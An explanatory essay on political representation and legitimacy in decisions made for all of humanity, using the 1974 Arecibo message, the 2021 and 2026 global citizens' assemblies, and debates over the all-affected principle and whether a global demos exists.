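# Can Anyone Decide for All of Humanity? Representation, Shared Values and Diversity Among Decision-Makers

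## What it means to decide for humanity

Some decisions affect everyone alive and people not yet born, and in practice a limited number of people always make them. Political philosophers have long asked whether anyone can make such a decision on behalf of humanity, and what sort of group would make it best. Ethics also bears on these questions, as does social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Representation here means acting or speaking for others in a way that counts as theirs. Legitimacy means a decision-maker's right to decide for others, which is separate from whether it decides well.

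### The Arecibo message

On 16 November 1974, astronomers at the Arecibo Observatory in Puerto Rico used a new radio transmitter to send a picture toward Messier 13, a star cluster about 25,000 light-years away. The picture consisted of 1,679 binary digits, which a recipient would have to arrange in a grid of 23 by 73. It showed the numbers from one to ten, the chemistry of DNA, a human figure, the solar system, the telescope and the size of the human population, then about 4.3 billion.

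Frank Drake, who directed the centre that ran the observatory, designed most of the Arecibo message. *The Arecibo Message* (Cooper and Merritt, 2024) reports that his administrative assistant, Jane Allen, suggested ending the ceremony for the telescope's upgrade with a transmission, and that Drake kept it to three minutes so that the guests would not get bored. His daughter, the journalist Nadia Drake, writes in Scientific American's *The Arecibo Message, Earth's First Interstellar Transmission, Turns 50* that he picked the target because it would be overhead at the right time, and that most of the colleagues he asked for ideas declined. By her account, John Davis, a US congressman from Georgia, gave the go-ahead on the day, and a colleague of Drake's pressed the button. *SETI and Democracy* (Hatfield and Trueblood, 2020) puts the team behind the message at about four people. Nobody announced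 the transmission until the day of the ceremony.

Within days Drake received an angry letter from Sir Martin Ryle, Britain's Astronomer Royal. Ryle also asked the International Astronomical Union to condemn what Drake had done, but it did not. According to Sullivan (1979), in *What If We Succeed?*, Ryle argued that nobody should attempt contact without international agreement, because whoever received a message might not be friendly and might see the Earth as a place to colonise.

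### The right to decide and the quality of the decision

Ryle objected both that the transmission was dangerous and that Drake had no right to make it for everyone. Drake replied that no invasion fleet could cross such distances, which addressed only the danger. Most replies from other astronomers have also addressed only the danger. In Sullivan's account, Ronald Bracewell of Stanford dismissed as absurd the idea that so distant a civilisation would come to enslave us. The astrophysicist Emma Chapman, whose book Specktor excerpts in *'I have no doubt that life is out there'*, reports another reply, that radio and television signals have been escaping from Earth since their invention, so one more revealed nothing new. That is hard to reconcile with Drake's own speech at the ceremony. In the recording that Scientific American's *Reflecting on the Arecibo Message* plays, he tells his guests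 that even from Mars it had been essentially impossible to know of human life on Earth, and that the new transmitter had made the planet "exceedingly visible".

A person can think the message harmless and still deny that anyone had the right to send it. Michael Garrett, who directs the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics, takes this position. He told Cooper and Merritt that he considers the risk very low, and also that no individual, group or institute is entitled to speak for Earth. Billingham and Benford (2011), in *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate*, come close to it. They judged past messages so faint that nobody was likely to detect them, and they called for a moratorium all the same until there is an international consensus. Astronomers had already accepted a principle that nobody should answer an alien signal before "appropriate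 international consultations". If that is right for a reply, they argued, it is more clearly right for a call to strangers. (Their ground is partly risk, which they say nobody can put at zero.)

Conversely, if the whole world had voted in favour of sending and a disaster had followed, the voters would have had the right to decide but would have made the wrong choice.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* explains that one can judge a way of deciding instrumentally, by comparing its results with those of other methods, or intrinsically, by the values inherent in the method itself. Authority is a separate question, because someone may think democracy is the best method available and still deny that people have a duty to obey its decisions.

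The right to decide depends on the quality of the decision in one respect. A choice that affects nobody else needs nobody else's permission, so if there was no chance of harm, the complaint about permission loses most of its force. But the people who judged the risk negligible in 1974 were the same people who wanted to send the message. NASA was more careful with the Apollo 11 astronauts. It quarantined them on their return because nobody could rule out a biological hazard from the Moon. There is still no agreed estimate of the risk of sending messages to the stars. *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* (2022) surveys a literature in which some writers call the risk tiny, others potentially catastrophic, and others unknowable.

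No one now alive will find out who was right. *We sent a message to aliens 50 years ago* (Rosa-Aquino, 2024) reports an estimate that the first star in the signal's path is 395 light-years away, so no answer could come from there before about 2764. But people can argue today about whether the senders had the right to send the signal.

### What it takes to represent someone

Perhaps the senders had that right because they represented humanity. Most discussion of representation begins with Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which defines representing, at its simplest, as making present again. Pitkin distinguished several senses of the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out a separate test for each, and a person can pass one while failing another.

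Authorisation concerns how a representative came by the position, for example through an election or an appointment. Drake had been properly appointed to run the observatory, and voters in Georgia had elected Davis to Congress, but neither mandate covered 4.3 billion people. Even a good guess that most of them would have said yes is not authorisation, and the evidence for such a guess is limited. In 2019 Hatfield and Trueblood had a polling firm ask 2,000 British adults how they would vote in a worldwide referendum on replying to an alien message, and 56 per cent were for contact and 13 per cent against. The poll covered a single country, took place forty-five years after the 1974 message, and asked about a reply. Later senders tried to do better. In 2008 half a million of the 12 million members of the social network Bebo voted on the contents of a message. Far more people took part than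 the four who wrote the 1974 message, but nobody outside Bebo had authorised them either.

Accountability concerns what happens after a decision. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge points out that the word covers both explaining what one did and facing a penalty for it. Drake explained himself, at least to Ryle. Ryle asked only one body to censure Drake, and it declined. Drake has since died, centuries before the signal could reach anyone.

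Pitkin used the term descriptive representation for representation by likeness, the way a sample represents a population. By this standard, the senders represented humanity poorly. Richard Isaacman, a graduate student who helped with the design, told Rosa-Aquino that about 90 per cent of the message was the work of one 44-year-old white man. Drake had hoped that the human figure would look androgynous, but it looks male, and the height he gave as the human average, 1.76 metres, was his own. The message itself resembles humanity more closely than its senders did. Thomas Fossen, a philosopher who writes on representation, distinguishes acting for somebody from portraying somebody as something. As a portrait, most of the message is true of every human being, since everyone has DNA and lives on the third planet. Drake achieved this by leaving out nearly everything on which people differ, but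 a decision about whether to send a message at all has to take those differences into account.

The last of these tests is acting in someone's interest, which depends on what an interest is. Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician, thought interests had what Pitkin called "an objective, impersonal, unattached reality". If he was right, a few well-informed people could represent humanity without consulting anyone else. Others measure interests by the preferences that people express. Pitkin drew on both views, arguing that a representative should promote the interests of the represented while treating them as capable of judgement and acting so that they do not object. Ryle objected to the message, but almost everyone else had no chance to. Whether it served their interests depends on its outcome, which nobody knows.

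Someone can become a representative without meeting any of these standards. (Pitkin also described symbolic representation, which depends on whether people accept someone or something as standing for them, and the message has become enough of an icon since 1974 to have some claim to count.) Wendy Salkin, another philosopher, argues that an audience can make someone an informal representative simply by treating that person as the voice of a group. Any listener in Messier 13 who decoded the picture would presumably take it as coming from the inhabitants of Earth, which would make Drake Earth's spokesman. Salkin insists that this does not authorise the person, but it does give them power, which is why the matter worries people. Senders have transmitted at least two dozen more messages since, including an advertisement for Doritos, and they no longer need a government observatory to do it.

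### Three meanings of humanity

"Humanity" itself has at least three meanings in this debate, and arguments slide between them easily.

"Humanity" can mean everyone alive, the group a world referendum would consult. Size alone does not rule out such a referendum. Hatfield and Trueblood note that more than 614 million people voted in India's 2019 general election.

"Humanity" can mean everyone who will ever live. A reply to a message sent to the star cluster Messier 13 would arrive about 50,000 years after the message was sent, so no one who might receive it has been born yet. Even a unanimous vote of the living would not include these future people, and they cannot object.

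"Humanity" can also mean a collective agent that can form an intention, act on it and answer for it, as a state or a company can. Scientific American's anniversary article opens with humanity sending its first postcard to the stars. Taken literally, that requires such an agent, but an observatory sent the message in 1974. The United Nations may be the nearest thing to a collective agent for humanity, but Hatfield and Trueblood observe that democratic credentials vary enormously between jurisdictions. They also point out that the rule requiring international consultation before a reply does not specify what counts as consultation.

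The common mistake is to conclude that humanity has chosen something because it would be good for humanity, in the sense of all the people there are or will be. But a choice requires an agent, and humanity may not be one. This troubles some theorists less, because they think the claims that would-be representatives make about a group help bring it into being. On that view, speaking for humanity might help to create it. However, *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* points out that unelected representatives who create their own constituency are neither authorised beforehand nor held accountable afterwards.

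### Three kinds of diversity

Isaacman told Rosa-Aquino that anyone composing such a message now would want a wider range of "cultural and cognitive inputs". Many people share this instinct, but it conflates kinds of diversity that do not always occur together.

Demographic diversity means differences in traits such as sex, age, nationality and class. Including women on the drafting team would have given it some of this diversity, and might have helped Drake, who said he had trouble drawing a stick figure that looked female.

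Cognitive diversity means differences in how people with a shared goal represent a problem and search for solutions. Doug Vakoch, the president of METI International, which sends messages to the stars, wants aliens to understand those messages, as Drake did. But he doubts that pictures can be understood without explanation, and in 2017 he and his colleagues sent a signal designed for creatures without eyes.

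Value diversity is difference in what people ultimately want or think right. Sullivan contrasts the physicist Philip Morrison with George Wald, a Harvard biologist and Nobel laureate. Both assumed that aliens would be far more advanced than us. Morrison thought learning from them would enrich humanity. Wald could "conceive of no nightmare so terrifying" as communicating with them, because he thought people would come to depend on achievements that were not their own. More information about the aliens would not obviously resolve this disagreement.

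The usual argument for cognitive diversity is that a group with many perspectives is more likely to find the right answer to a problem, where "right" does not depend on who is deciding. This argument supports including Vakoch, who could improve Drake's message, but not Wald, who did not want it sent. There may be other good reasons to give Wald a seat, such as fairness to those who share his fears or protection against the group being wrong about what matters, but they need their own defence.

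There are also separate arguments for demographic diversity. The political theorist Melissa Williams holds that people whom another group has repeatedly betrayed have good reason to distrust representatives from that group. Her argument holds even if the new representatives think exactly as the old ones did. But a committee from six continents might still share one opinion, for example if all its members were radio astronomers eager for contact. In the British survey, answers were largely uncorrelated with age, sex, region, income and past votes, so changing a panel's demographic make-up would hardly have changed its opinions on this subject, though it might on others. Critics of rule by experts object that any test of expertise tends to select people of similar background, who share the same biases. This argument connects demographic diversity with better outcomes, but it needs evidence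 in each case that people of similar background do share those biases.

### Where the views divide

Some theorists would let a citizens' assembly decide for humanity, with members chosen by lottery so that they resemble the population. Sceptics reply that there is no global people for an assembly to represent. Others doubt that any procedure can merge conflicting values into a single will. On another view, a few people may act for everyone without asking, provided they do what everyone would endorse on reflection. Some theorists want the deciding group to include people who think differently from one another, because such groups solve problems better. Others want it to include people who want different things, so that people with one set of values don't hold all the power.

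The disagreement is partly about whether the right to decide matters more than the results, and about who counts as the humanity meant to benefit. It is also about the factual question of whether people's values already agree on most things, or would after enough honest discussion. Who decides matters much less if they do, but if they do not, or if discussion drives people further apart, the choice of deciders may determine most of the outcome before deliberation begins.

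## The view that an assembly chosen by lot can speak for humanity

Sortition, or choosing decision-makers by lottery, can produce a small group that is more representative of humanity than the four people who put together the Arecibo message. Its usual form today is the citizens' assembly, whose members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Organisers normally adjust the lottery so that the group resembles the population in characteristics such as age, sex and education. Ireland used bodies of this kind before changing its laws on same-sex marriage and abortion, and France held one on climate policy. In 2011 the political theorist John Dryzek and colleagues proposed an assembly for the whole world. Organisers have since held two, in 2021 and 2026.

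### Why choose by lot

The people who usually speak in world politics are diplomats, officials, company heads and campaigners. Hardly any of them left school before they were twelve, but about a third of the world's people left that early or never went, according to figures used by the organisers of the 2021 Global Assembly. A lottery can include such people in roughly their real proportion, so no member needs a mandate from a region or a class. Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023) write in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, the main evaluation of that assembly, that its members "represented only themselves", while the group as a whole resembled humanity. Pitkin called this descriptive representation.

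An opinion poll reaches more people than an assembly for less money, so it would be the better choice if likeness to the population were all that mattered. Supporters of assemblies reply that a poll records what people think before they have had much chance to consider the question. CAST's *Citizens Climate Assemblies* (2021), from a British research centre, reports that mixed groups of citizens who began with little knowledge came to back far-reaching climate policies, often going further than polls would suggest. On this view, an assembly estimates what the population would conclude if everyone had the same weeks to study the question. But by the last session the members know much more than the people they resemble, so their conclusions are poor evidence of what humanity thinks now.

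Members also have no party or state to serve. A delegate to the UN climate talks carries a government's instructions, and a politician has an election to win, but a farmer chosen by lot has neither. Many governments would not allow free elections to a world parliament, a problem that a lottery avoids. The organisers of the 2021 Global Assembly argued that the public sees citizens' assemblies as highly legitimate because their members are a representative sample and not politicians, whom many people distrust. But this argument is about what people will accept, and people can trust a body that has no right to decide for them.

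In his foreword to the evaluation, Dryzek argues that it is unfair to measure a global assembly only against an ideal of equality and democracy, because the other ways for citizens to take part in world politics are all so poor. He calls the public consultations behind the UN's 2015 development goals haphazard and largely inconsequential. He thinks that campaign groups do valuable work, but that they don't resemble the world's population and that organisations from rich countries dominate them.

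### The assembly of 2021

The Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis asked 100 people how humanity could address that crisis "in a fair and effective way". Civil society groups ran it, mostly over Zoom. Its evaluators had ties to the assembly. Their research centre at the University of Canberra was a founding partner, the lead author had chaired an advisory committee, and another author had taken notes in the sessions. They disclose these ties, and their findings are often unflattering to the assembly.

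Selection began in July 2021, when an algorithm drew 100 points on the world map. Points were more likely to fall where more people live, and a cap stopped the largest countries from taking more than their share. China and India got 18 points each, the United States five and Indonesia four. The points fell in 49 countries and territories. By chance, Singapore had a member, while Japan, Mexico and Vietnam, with around 100 million people or more each, had none. Haiti, the Bahamas and the Pacific islands, which are among the places that climate change affects most, also had none.

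The organisers then found a community organisation near each point to act as host and recruit candidates within 200 kilometres. Hosts had to recruit by knocking on doors or following chains of acquaintance, with at least two degrees of separation between host and candidate. A second lottery picked one person for each point from a pool of 675, so that the final hundred matched the world's population on several measures.

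Many hosts could not follow the rules. Covid lockdowns prevented door-knocking in many places, and hosts in authoritarian countries found it hard to approach strangers about a political event. One host in a Latin American city told the evaluators that recruiting in the street was too dangerous and that candidates had to be people they already knew. Some members were friends of their hosts or had met them on language courses or in campaign work. Curato and colleagues point out that recruiting this way favours people who already have connections to such organisations.

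On the traits that the organisers measured, the match was close all the same:

| Trait | World target (%) | Members (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 49.6 | 50 |
| Under 25 | 20.6 | 20 |
| 60 and over | 18.1 | 17 |
| No schooling, or left before 12 | 32.5 | 32 |
| Left school at 12 to 19 | 51.5 | 47 |
| Left school at 20 or later | 16.0 | 21 |
| Thinks climate change is a global crisis | 58.9 | 60 |
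| Does not think so | 33.1 | 32 |

The largest gap is in education. People who had studied into their twenties were over-represented by five percentage points, and most of the corresponding shortfall was among those who left school in their teens. The age targets covered only people aged fifteen and over, so the design left out the quarter of humanity younger than that.

The members met for 68 hours over 11 weeks, mostly in groups of four to six, each with a facilitator, a notetaker and any interpreters it needed. They studied an information booklet and watched experts speak, then drafted a People's Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth in time for COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow. They followed the conference online and approved a revised version of the declaration by majority vote in December.

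Curato and colleagues found that the members learned a great deal and argued rather little. Many of them described the assembly as a classroom and treated the facilitators as teachers. In some sessions the facilitator went round the screen asking each person in turn, and one facilitator complained that people repeated the booklet in other words when asked what they thought. Facilitators sometimes put forward values of their own. Members were also very polite. One, from Southeast Asia, wanted to bring up a Chinese-owned coal plant on their home island, but kept quiet so as not to offend a Chinese member of the group. The Declaration called for a law against ecocide, the mass destruction of nature, and the groups hardly examined how such a law would work. The evaluators were therefore unsurprised that the members had chosen the most ambitious path on offer, since nobody had discussed the trade-offs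 in any depth. (Their interviews concentrated on members from disadvantaged backgrounds, so they know less about how the better-off found it.)

Most experts appeared in recorded videos, which suited members with bad connections but meant that members could not ask these experts questions. One member wanted to know why a speaker from the Cook Islands had talked only about women artisans, but had nobody to ask. The evaluation records only one plenary at which members could question experts directly.

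Governments did little with the Declaration. No parliament or head of state had asked for it, so none had to respond. Curato and colleagues conclude that the assembly began to take part in climate politics but had difficulty influencing negotiations and policy. After the conference, speakers explained to the members how their Declaration differed from the pact that governments had signed in Glasgow. The clearest effects were on the members, who said they felt more confident discussing climate change and had changed things in their daily lives.

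### The assembly of 2026

The second assembly had a narrower subject and the backing of a government. Iswe, a British foundation, convened it to support Brazil, which held the presidency of the COP30 climate conference and wanted citizens to have a formal place in the UN climate talks. The assembly considered what changes, "if any", people should make to how they grow, share, eat and use food, so that everyone has enough and the world tackles climate change.

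Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly*, which the organisers wrote beforehand, describes how members were selected. In September 2025 an algorithm used a NASA database to draw points on the map. It capped the number of points per country and UN region, included at least 60 countries, and gave slightly more weight to the countries most vulnerable to climate change. Hosts near each point then recruited five to ten candidates, and in January a second algorithm chose one candidate per point so that the group resembled the world in gender, age, education and other traits.

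The extra weight for vulnerable countries follows a suggestion in the 2021 evaluation. Drawing points by population roughly satisfies the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Curato and colleagues thought organisers should also consider a rival principle, which gives the most say to those most deeply affected. The two principles conflict because every extra seat for a threatened island makes the group less like humanity as a whole.

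The 105 members met online for 42 hours, in 14 sessions between 17 January and 14 March 2026, and agreed on 22 Calls to Action. Rich Wilson, who heads Iswe, writes in *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (Democracy Without Borders, 2026) that every call passed with at least 85 per cent support. Under one call, at least three-quarters of farm subsidies would reward sustainable practice instead of volume. Another would protect forests and phase down industrial animal farming. Wilson says support for that position shifted by 29 percentage points during the deliberations, including among members from livestock-farming communities.

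These figures are impressive if they are right, but they come from the organiser. The organiser also produced the full report on methods and outputs listed in Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies*. The Orbital's *Rethinking How We Feed the World*, a brief item in a news digest, puts agreement at 70 per cent or more, which is consistent with Wilson's figure of 85 per cent but does not confirm it. For the shift on animal farming, Wilson gives neither the starting level nor the wording of the question. A rise from 60 to 89 per cent would mean something different from a rise from 20 to 49.

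Wilson also writes that nobody engineered the shift, and that it proved people "get there by themselves" when they have time and evidence. The figure cannot show that. Thirty or so people changed their minds after weeks of hearing selected witnesses and talking to one another, and without a comparison group there is no telling how much of the change came from the evidence, how much from the selection of witnesses and how much from the wish to agree. (Experiments on discussion, which come later, separate some of these influences.)

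The next assembly was to be on artificial intelligence. In January 2026, Wilson wrote in DeSmog's *As the UN General Assembly Turns 80* that discussions on AI would follow later in the year. There is no sign so far that they have taken place, and in September 2026 the outputs in Global Citizens' Assembly's *Insights and news* concerned only food and climate. In a 2026 white paper, which Davies summarises in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Wilson and others ask funders and political leaders to help build a route for citizens into AI governance, which they describe as still to come.

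### What 105 people can tell us about eight billion

Suppose the 105 members were a simple random sample, meaning that everyone on Earth had the same chance of selection, independently of everyone else. If half of humanity held some opinion, the share of members holding it would have a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 105), or about 4.9 percentage points, across draws. About 95 draws in 100 would fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the true figure, a margin of error of 9.6 points either way. A vote of 55 to 45 percent would therefore be very weak evidence of which side most people would take after the same deliberation, but a vote of 85 to 15 would leave hardly any doubt.

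A random draw can, however, miss a small minority entirely. If a share *p* of the population holds a view, the probability that none of *n* randomly chosen members holds it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an assembly of 105 and a view held by one person in a hundred, this is 0.99¹⁰⁵, or about 35 per cent. One person in a hundred is some 80 million people worldwide, more than the population of France. The probability rises to 90 per cent for a view held by one person in a thousand and falls to about half of one per cent for a view held by one in twenty.

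Even when someone in the assembly holds a view shared by one person in a hundred, they will most often be the only member who does, and may well say nothing in a polite group of five. A larger assembly would help, but it would need 299 members to bring the chance that nobody holds the view below 5 per cent, and 420 to halve the margin of error.

A view can still be heard even if no assembly member holds it, as long as a witness explains it. George Wald's fear of contact with aliens might be rare, but a witness could present it in a few minutes. However, the smaller a minority is, the more it depends on the organisers to invite such a witness.

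The real assemblies departed from simple random sampling in both helpful and harmful ways. Balancing the group by age, sex and education makes it more representative than pure chance would on those traits and on any opinions that go with them. In 2021 the organisers also balanced it by opinion on climate change. Spreading the points across the map helps in the same way, although it still left out Japan, which has about 1.6 per cent of the world's people. In a purely random draw of 100 people, a country of that size would be missing about one time in five. The quotas and the extra weight for vulnerable countries, however, deliberately gave people in different places unequal chances of being chosen.

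Recruitment is the more serious departure from random selection. Once a location had been drawn, a person's chance of selection depended on whether the host could find them, perhaps on whether the host already knew them, and on whether they were willing to spend dozens of hours on video calls with strangers. Someone who trusts no official body, or whose family would not allow them to take part, is unlikely to have agreed. The margin of error does not account for this kind of bias, and an assembly of 10,000 recruited in the same way would be just as biased.

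### Objections and replies

The simplest objection is that nobody authorised the members. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) explains that most citizens' assemblies have a mandate from a politician or political body, which sets the question and then decides how to respond. President Macron, for example, gave the French climate convention its mandate. The 2021 assembly had no such sponsor, and Carnegie describes it as a "claimed space", the sociologist John Gaventa's term for a forum that people set up for themselves. Brazil backed the 2026 assembly, but it can lend authority only over its own affairs. Some critics go further and say that no global people exists to give a mandate.

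One reply is that a fair lottery treats everyone as equals much as an election does, by giving each person an equal chance of a seat instead of an equal vote. The chance of getting one of 105 seats is about one in 78 million, but the chance that one vote will decide a large national election is also small. I think the comparison fails for any such lottery because people on the losing side of an election at least took part and knew it was happening, whereas nearly everyone alive had never heard of either assembly.

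A better reply is that people who only give advice need less authority than people who give orders. The members of the 2026 assembly told governments what they thought after 42 hours of work, and nobody needs permission to do that. This seems right, but it defends the assembly only as an adviser and leaves open whether such a group could ever decide for humanity. It also doesn't solve the problem of accountability. Nobody can vote a member out or penalise a bad recommendation, for the same reason that no party can pressure a member.

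Critics also object that the organisers can steer the answer because they choose the question and the experts. In 2021 the central group of organisers had ten members, six of them in Europe. A committee of nine experts, three of them based in Britain, advised on the question and the information materials and chose the first witnesses. The committee focused on what the world could do within five years, and so set aside "degrowth", the idea that rich economies should shrink. Curato and colleagues compared the committee's discussions with those of the assembly's members and found much the same views missing from both. Hardly anyone attacked capitalism or economic growth as such, and there was little discussion of adapting to climate change, which matters most in poor countries.

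The members denied climate change no more than the committee did, even though a third of them had said at recruitment that they did not think it was a global crisis. The evaluators conjecture that the framing of the evidence explains the missing views, but there are other possible explanations. Many members told the evaluators that they had known too little to answer the recruitment question meaningfully, so some of those counted as sceptics may never have been. Still, a group that matches the world's population on paper can evidently have a much narrower discussion than the world does.

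Defenders can say that somebody sets the agenda of every deliberating body, including parliaments. They can also point to remedies. According to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly process*, the later speakers in 2021 addressed topics that the members had proposed. The evaluators recommend letting citizens help to set the agenda, and assigning researchers to each small group to look up answers. The words "if any" in the 2026 question at least allowed members to answer that nothing should change. But the subject, food, came out of talks between the organisers, Brazil's government and others. Claire Mellier, one of the people behind the assembly, told International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that promotes democracy, that they had picked food because it is controversial and forces people to face hard trade-offs. That is a respectable reason, but the 105 members had no part in the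 choice. And if a state helps to choose an assembly's subject, the assembly is not entirely free of states, even when no state instructs its members.

The last objection is that the recommendations bind no one. Wilson accepts this, writing that whether governments listen "is up to them". He cites the French convention as evidence that advice can have effects, since several of its 149 proposals are now law. But France has a government and a parliament that can turn a proposal into law, and there is no global equivalent. A global assembly has to persuade nearly two hundred governments separately, or get them to agree with one another, which they were already failing to do. Dryzek and others hope that repeated assemblies will gain influence as people get used to them, as other international institutions have. Governments could also promise in advance to respond in public to each recommendation,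 which would take little effort and which some already do for their own assemblies. If governments agreed to be bound by the recommendations, the members would be deciding for humanity, and it would matter far more that nobody had chosen them.

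## The view that there is no global people to represent

Some critics of the global assemblies say that nobody could have given them a mandate, because there is no global people, or demos, meaning a set of people entitled to take part in a democratic decision. In a national election the demos is already settled, and is usually the adult citizens of the state. Nobody has settled who the voters are for decisions that affect all of humanity, and settling it by a vote would require first deciding who could take part in that vote.

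### The boundary problem

A vote on who should have a say in sending messages to the stars would need an electorate. Choosing that electorate by vote would require another electorate, and so on without end. Theorists call this the boundary problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Democracy* explains that many regard it as a paradox, because democratic theory has no internal way of deciding who "the people" are. States mostly avoid the problem because wars and treaties set their borders before they held elections.

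Something other than a vote therefore has to settle who may vote, and the best-known proposal is the all-affected principle. *Can there be a global demos?* (List and Koenig-Archibugi, 2009) traces the principle's political use to the thirteenth century, when Edward I of England summoned his bishops and abbots to Parliament with the maxim that what touches all should be approved by all.

In 2007, the philosopher Robert Goodin followed the principle to its conclusion. He asked why nations and neighbourhoods seem natural groups to make decisions together. He argued that a shared history or ancestry is morally arbitrary and matters only because people who share one usually affect each other's interests. If so, membership in the electorate should depend on whose interests are affected.

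But whom a decision affects depends partly on what the voters decide. Imagine a rich country voting on whether to give a twentieth of its income to a poor one. If it votes no, nothing changes in the poor country, but its people still had a stake in the vote because they would have been far better off if it had gone the other way. Valentini, in *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?*, makes the same point about taxes, saying that keeping the old system affects everyone who would have fared differently under the new one. So the electorate has to include everyone whom any of the options could affect, and voters can put almost any option on the agenda. Goodin concluded that, in principle, nearly everyone in the world should have a vote on nearly everything, though he also discussed ways of softening this conclusion.

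Territorial electorates used to make more sense. According to *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), people who live close together tend to deal with each other more often, more deeply, more predictably and on more subjects. In a closed country, such as Japan just before Commodore Perry's arrival, the state's decisions affected more or less only the people who lived there. Trade, war and pollution have since weakened the connection between where people live and whose decisions affect them. So have laws that apply abroad. Many states now claim the right to prosecute foreigners for planning terrorism or forging currency in other countries. Because of such laws, even the narrower all-subjected principle, which gives a say only to those whom a law binds or coerces, would enlarge the electorate well beyond a state's borders.

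### The woman with four suitors

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick tested the idea that people should have a say in decisions that deeply affect them by imagining a woman with four suitors. Her choice matters greatly to all four men, and to anyone else who hopes to marry one of them. Yet nobody would propose that the woman and the four men vote on whom she marries. Nozick concluded that people have a right to affect others deeply in some ways.

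Weighting the votes by how much each person has at stake doesn't help. The woman choosing among her suitors would have the most weight, but each suitor would have a little, and the political theorist Stilz replies in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* that they should have none. Most defenders of the principle therefore make an exception for choices that fall within somebody's rights, but Stilz argues that the exception keeps growing. Harvard rejected 35,315 applicants in 2016. They outnumbered its students and faculty, so with a vote each they could have admitted themselves. The Navajo Nation may choose which language its schools teach in, even though the choice affects textbook sellers and English teachers elsewhere. If a whole people can have such rights, she argues, then a theory of rights determines who should vote, and the all-affected principle contributes very little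 to the answer.

Nozick's example shows that having a stake in a decision is not enough to entitle someone to a vote on it. It is a weaker argument against a global say in decisions made for humanity. The woman has a right to choose alone because it is her life and her marriage, but nobody has a comparable claim to decide alone whether Earth should send messages to extraterrestrials.

### What the sceptics think is missing

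David Miller, a political theorist at Oxford, thinks the principle starts from the wrong question. List and Koenig-Archibugi report that he contrasts liberals with radical democrats. Liberals value democracy mainly as a means of protecting interests, so they want to include everyone whose interests are at stake. Radical democrats value it mainly for its own sake and ask which qualities a group needs to govern itself. Their answer includes sympathy, trust, stable relationships and some agreement on ethical principles. Without these, the losers of a vote have little reason to accept the result, because they can't count on the winners to respect any limits.

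Miller and others think that humanity lacks these qualities. The political scientist Robert Keohane says there is no global public with "a sense of common destiny" and a habit of discussing policy together. The philosopher Will Kymlicka holds that people share a fate in the relevant sense only if they care about each other's fate and want to share it, so being exposed to the same forces is not enough.

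These sceptics still accept limits on how states may treat outsiders. Miller favours international law that forbids the worst harms, but not a global electorate to make it. Others would leave global matters to governments, each representing its own citizens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that only about half the world's states are democracies, so this would leave much of humanity with no democratic representative.

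Stilz objects instead that a global electorate would override the self-determination of peoples. Defenders of the all-affected principle often say that a vote makes the decisions people live under their own. She replies that one vote among seven billion gives nobody control over anything. Friends at a restaurant who take a majority vote on what each of them will eat are no freer than if they had ordered for themselves. In her view, people govern themselves when they share a commitment to a political enterprise and to a way of running it. For example, Stilz often disagrees with her colleagues about whom to hire, but she would still resent it if a dean overruled them and hired the candidate Stilz preferred.

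In her strongest example, which is imaginary, the United States annexes its zone of occupied Germany in 1945 after a referendum in which each German's and each American's vote counts equally. The annexation passes because the Americans far outnumber the Germans. It is illegitimate even though everyone most directly concerned had a vote.

Stilz also doubts that voting by everyone affected would produce fair results. She borrows a case from Goodin in which factories in Peru pollute Bolivia's air. If the two countries vote together, some 30 million Peruvians can outvote 10 million Bolivians and keep polluting. Each Bolivian vote would have to count more than three times as much as a Peruvian one to prevent this, and the two sides would probably not agree on the weights. A commission that heard both sides might be fairer, though neither public would control it.

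Stilz's argument counts only partly against giving everyone a say in decisions that bind humanity. She accepts that a people has no right to do significant harm to others, and that others may require it to join global institutions when basic justice depends on them, as with climate change. Her argument therefore protects Navajo schools, but not an observatory in Puerto Rico whose signal might endanger everybody. For choices like the observatory's, her main remaining objection is that voters know and care too little about distant people, which may be true now but may not last. Somebody would also have to appoint the courts and oversight bodies she prefers, and she leaves open whether equal respect for persons might still require a global vote.

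### Four readings of a slogan

Writers on the European Union coined the slogan "no demos, no democracy", and sceptics have since applied it to the world. Valentini finds four claims in it and tests each against the conditions she thinks an ideal must meet to be worth pursuing. The ideal must be desirable, it must not have been shown to be infeasible, and people must be able to reach it without doing too much damage on the way.

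On one reading, global democracy is undesirable because no decision applies to everyone. Valentini thinks this is false on either of the main principles. Climate policy, trade and finance affect nearly everyone. Border controls also coerce nearly everyone, as the philosopher Arash Abizadeh has argued, because they restrict where people may go. Miller replies that a closed border only prevents people from doing one thing and does not force them to do another, but Valentini answers that one could describe tax law the same way. The theorist Thomas Christiano objects that equal votes are fair only among people with roughly equal stakes, and that people in the Maldives have more to lose from climate change than people in Britain. Valentini would give those with more at stake a larger say. She admits that people will dispute how large the stakes are, but thinks some differences are too plain to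 deny reasonably.

The slogan can also mean that global democracy would not work at present, and Valentini agrees. She imagines a democratic world climate organisation voting that the United States must take in millions of refugees from countries being submerged by rising seas, which the United States would almost certainly refuse to do. But she does not think this makes the ideal worthless. When slavery was a dominant practice, abolition was still worth pursuing, even though nobody could have shown in detail how to achieve it or what would replace slavery.

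A bolder claim is that a global people could never exist. Some argue that solidarity cannot extend to all of humanity. Valentini replies that large democracies already function without much solidarity, and that an unemployed Spaniard may feel closer to an unemployed American than to a Spanish banker. Kant feared that only a despot could impose agreement on the whole world, and John Rawls partly followed him. Valentini answers that democracy needs agreement only on fundamentals, which Canada and India have sustained among very different communities. Robert Dahl, a theorist of democracy, doubted that citizens could follow global politics. Valentini points out that parties already condense information for voters, and that members of the European Parliament vote along party lines more than national ones.

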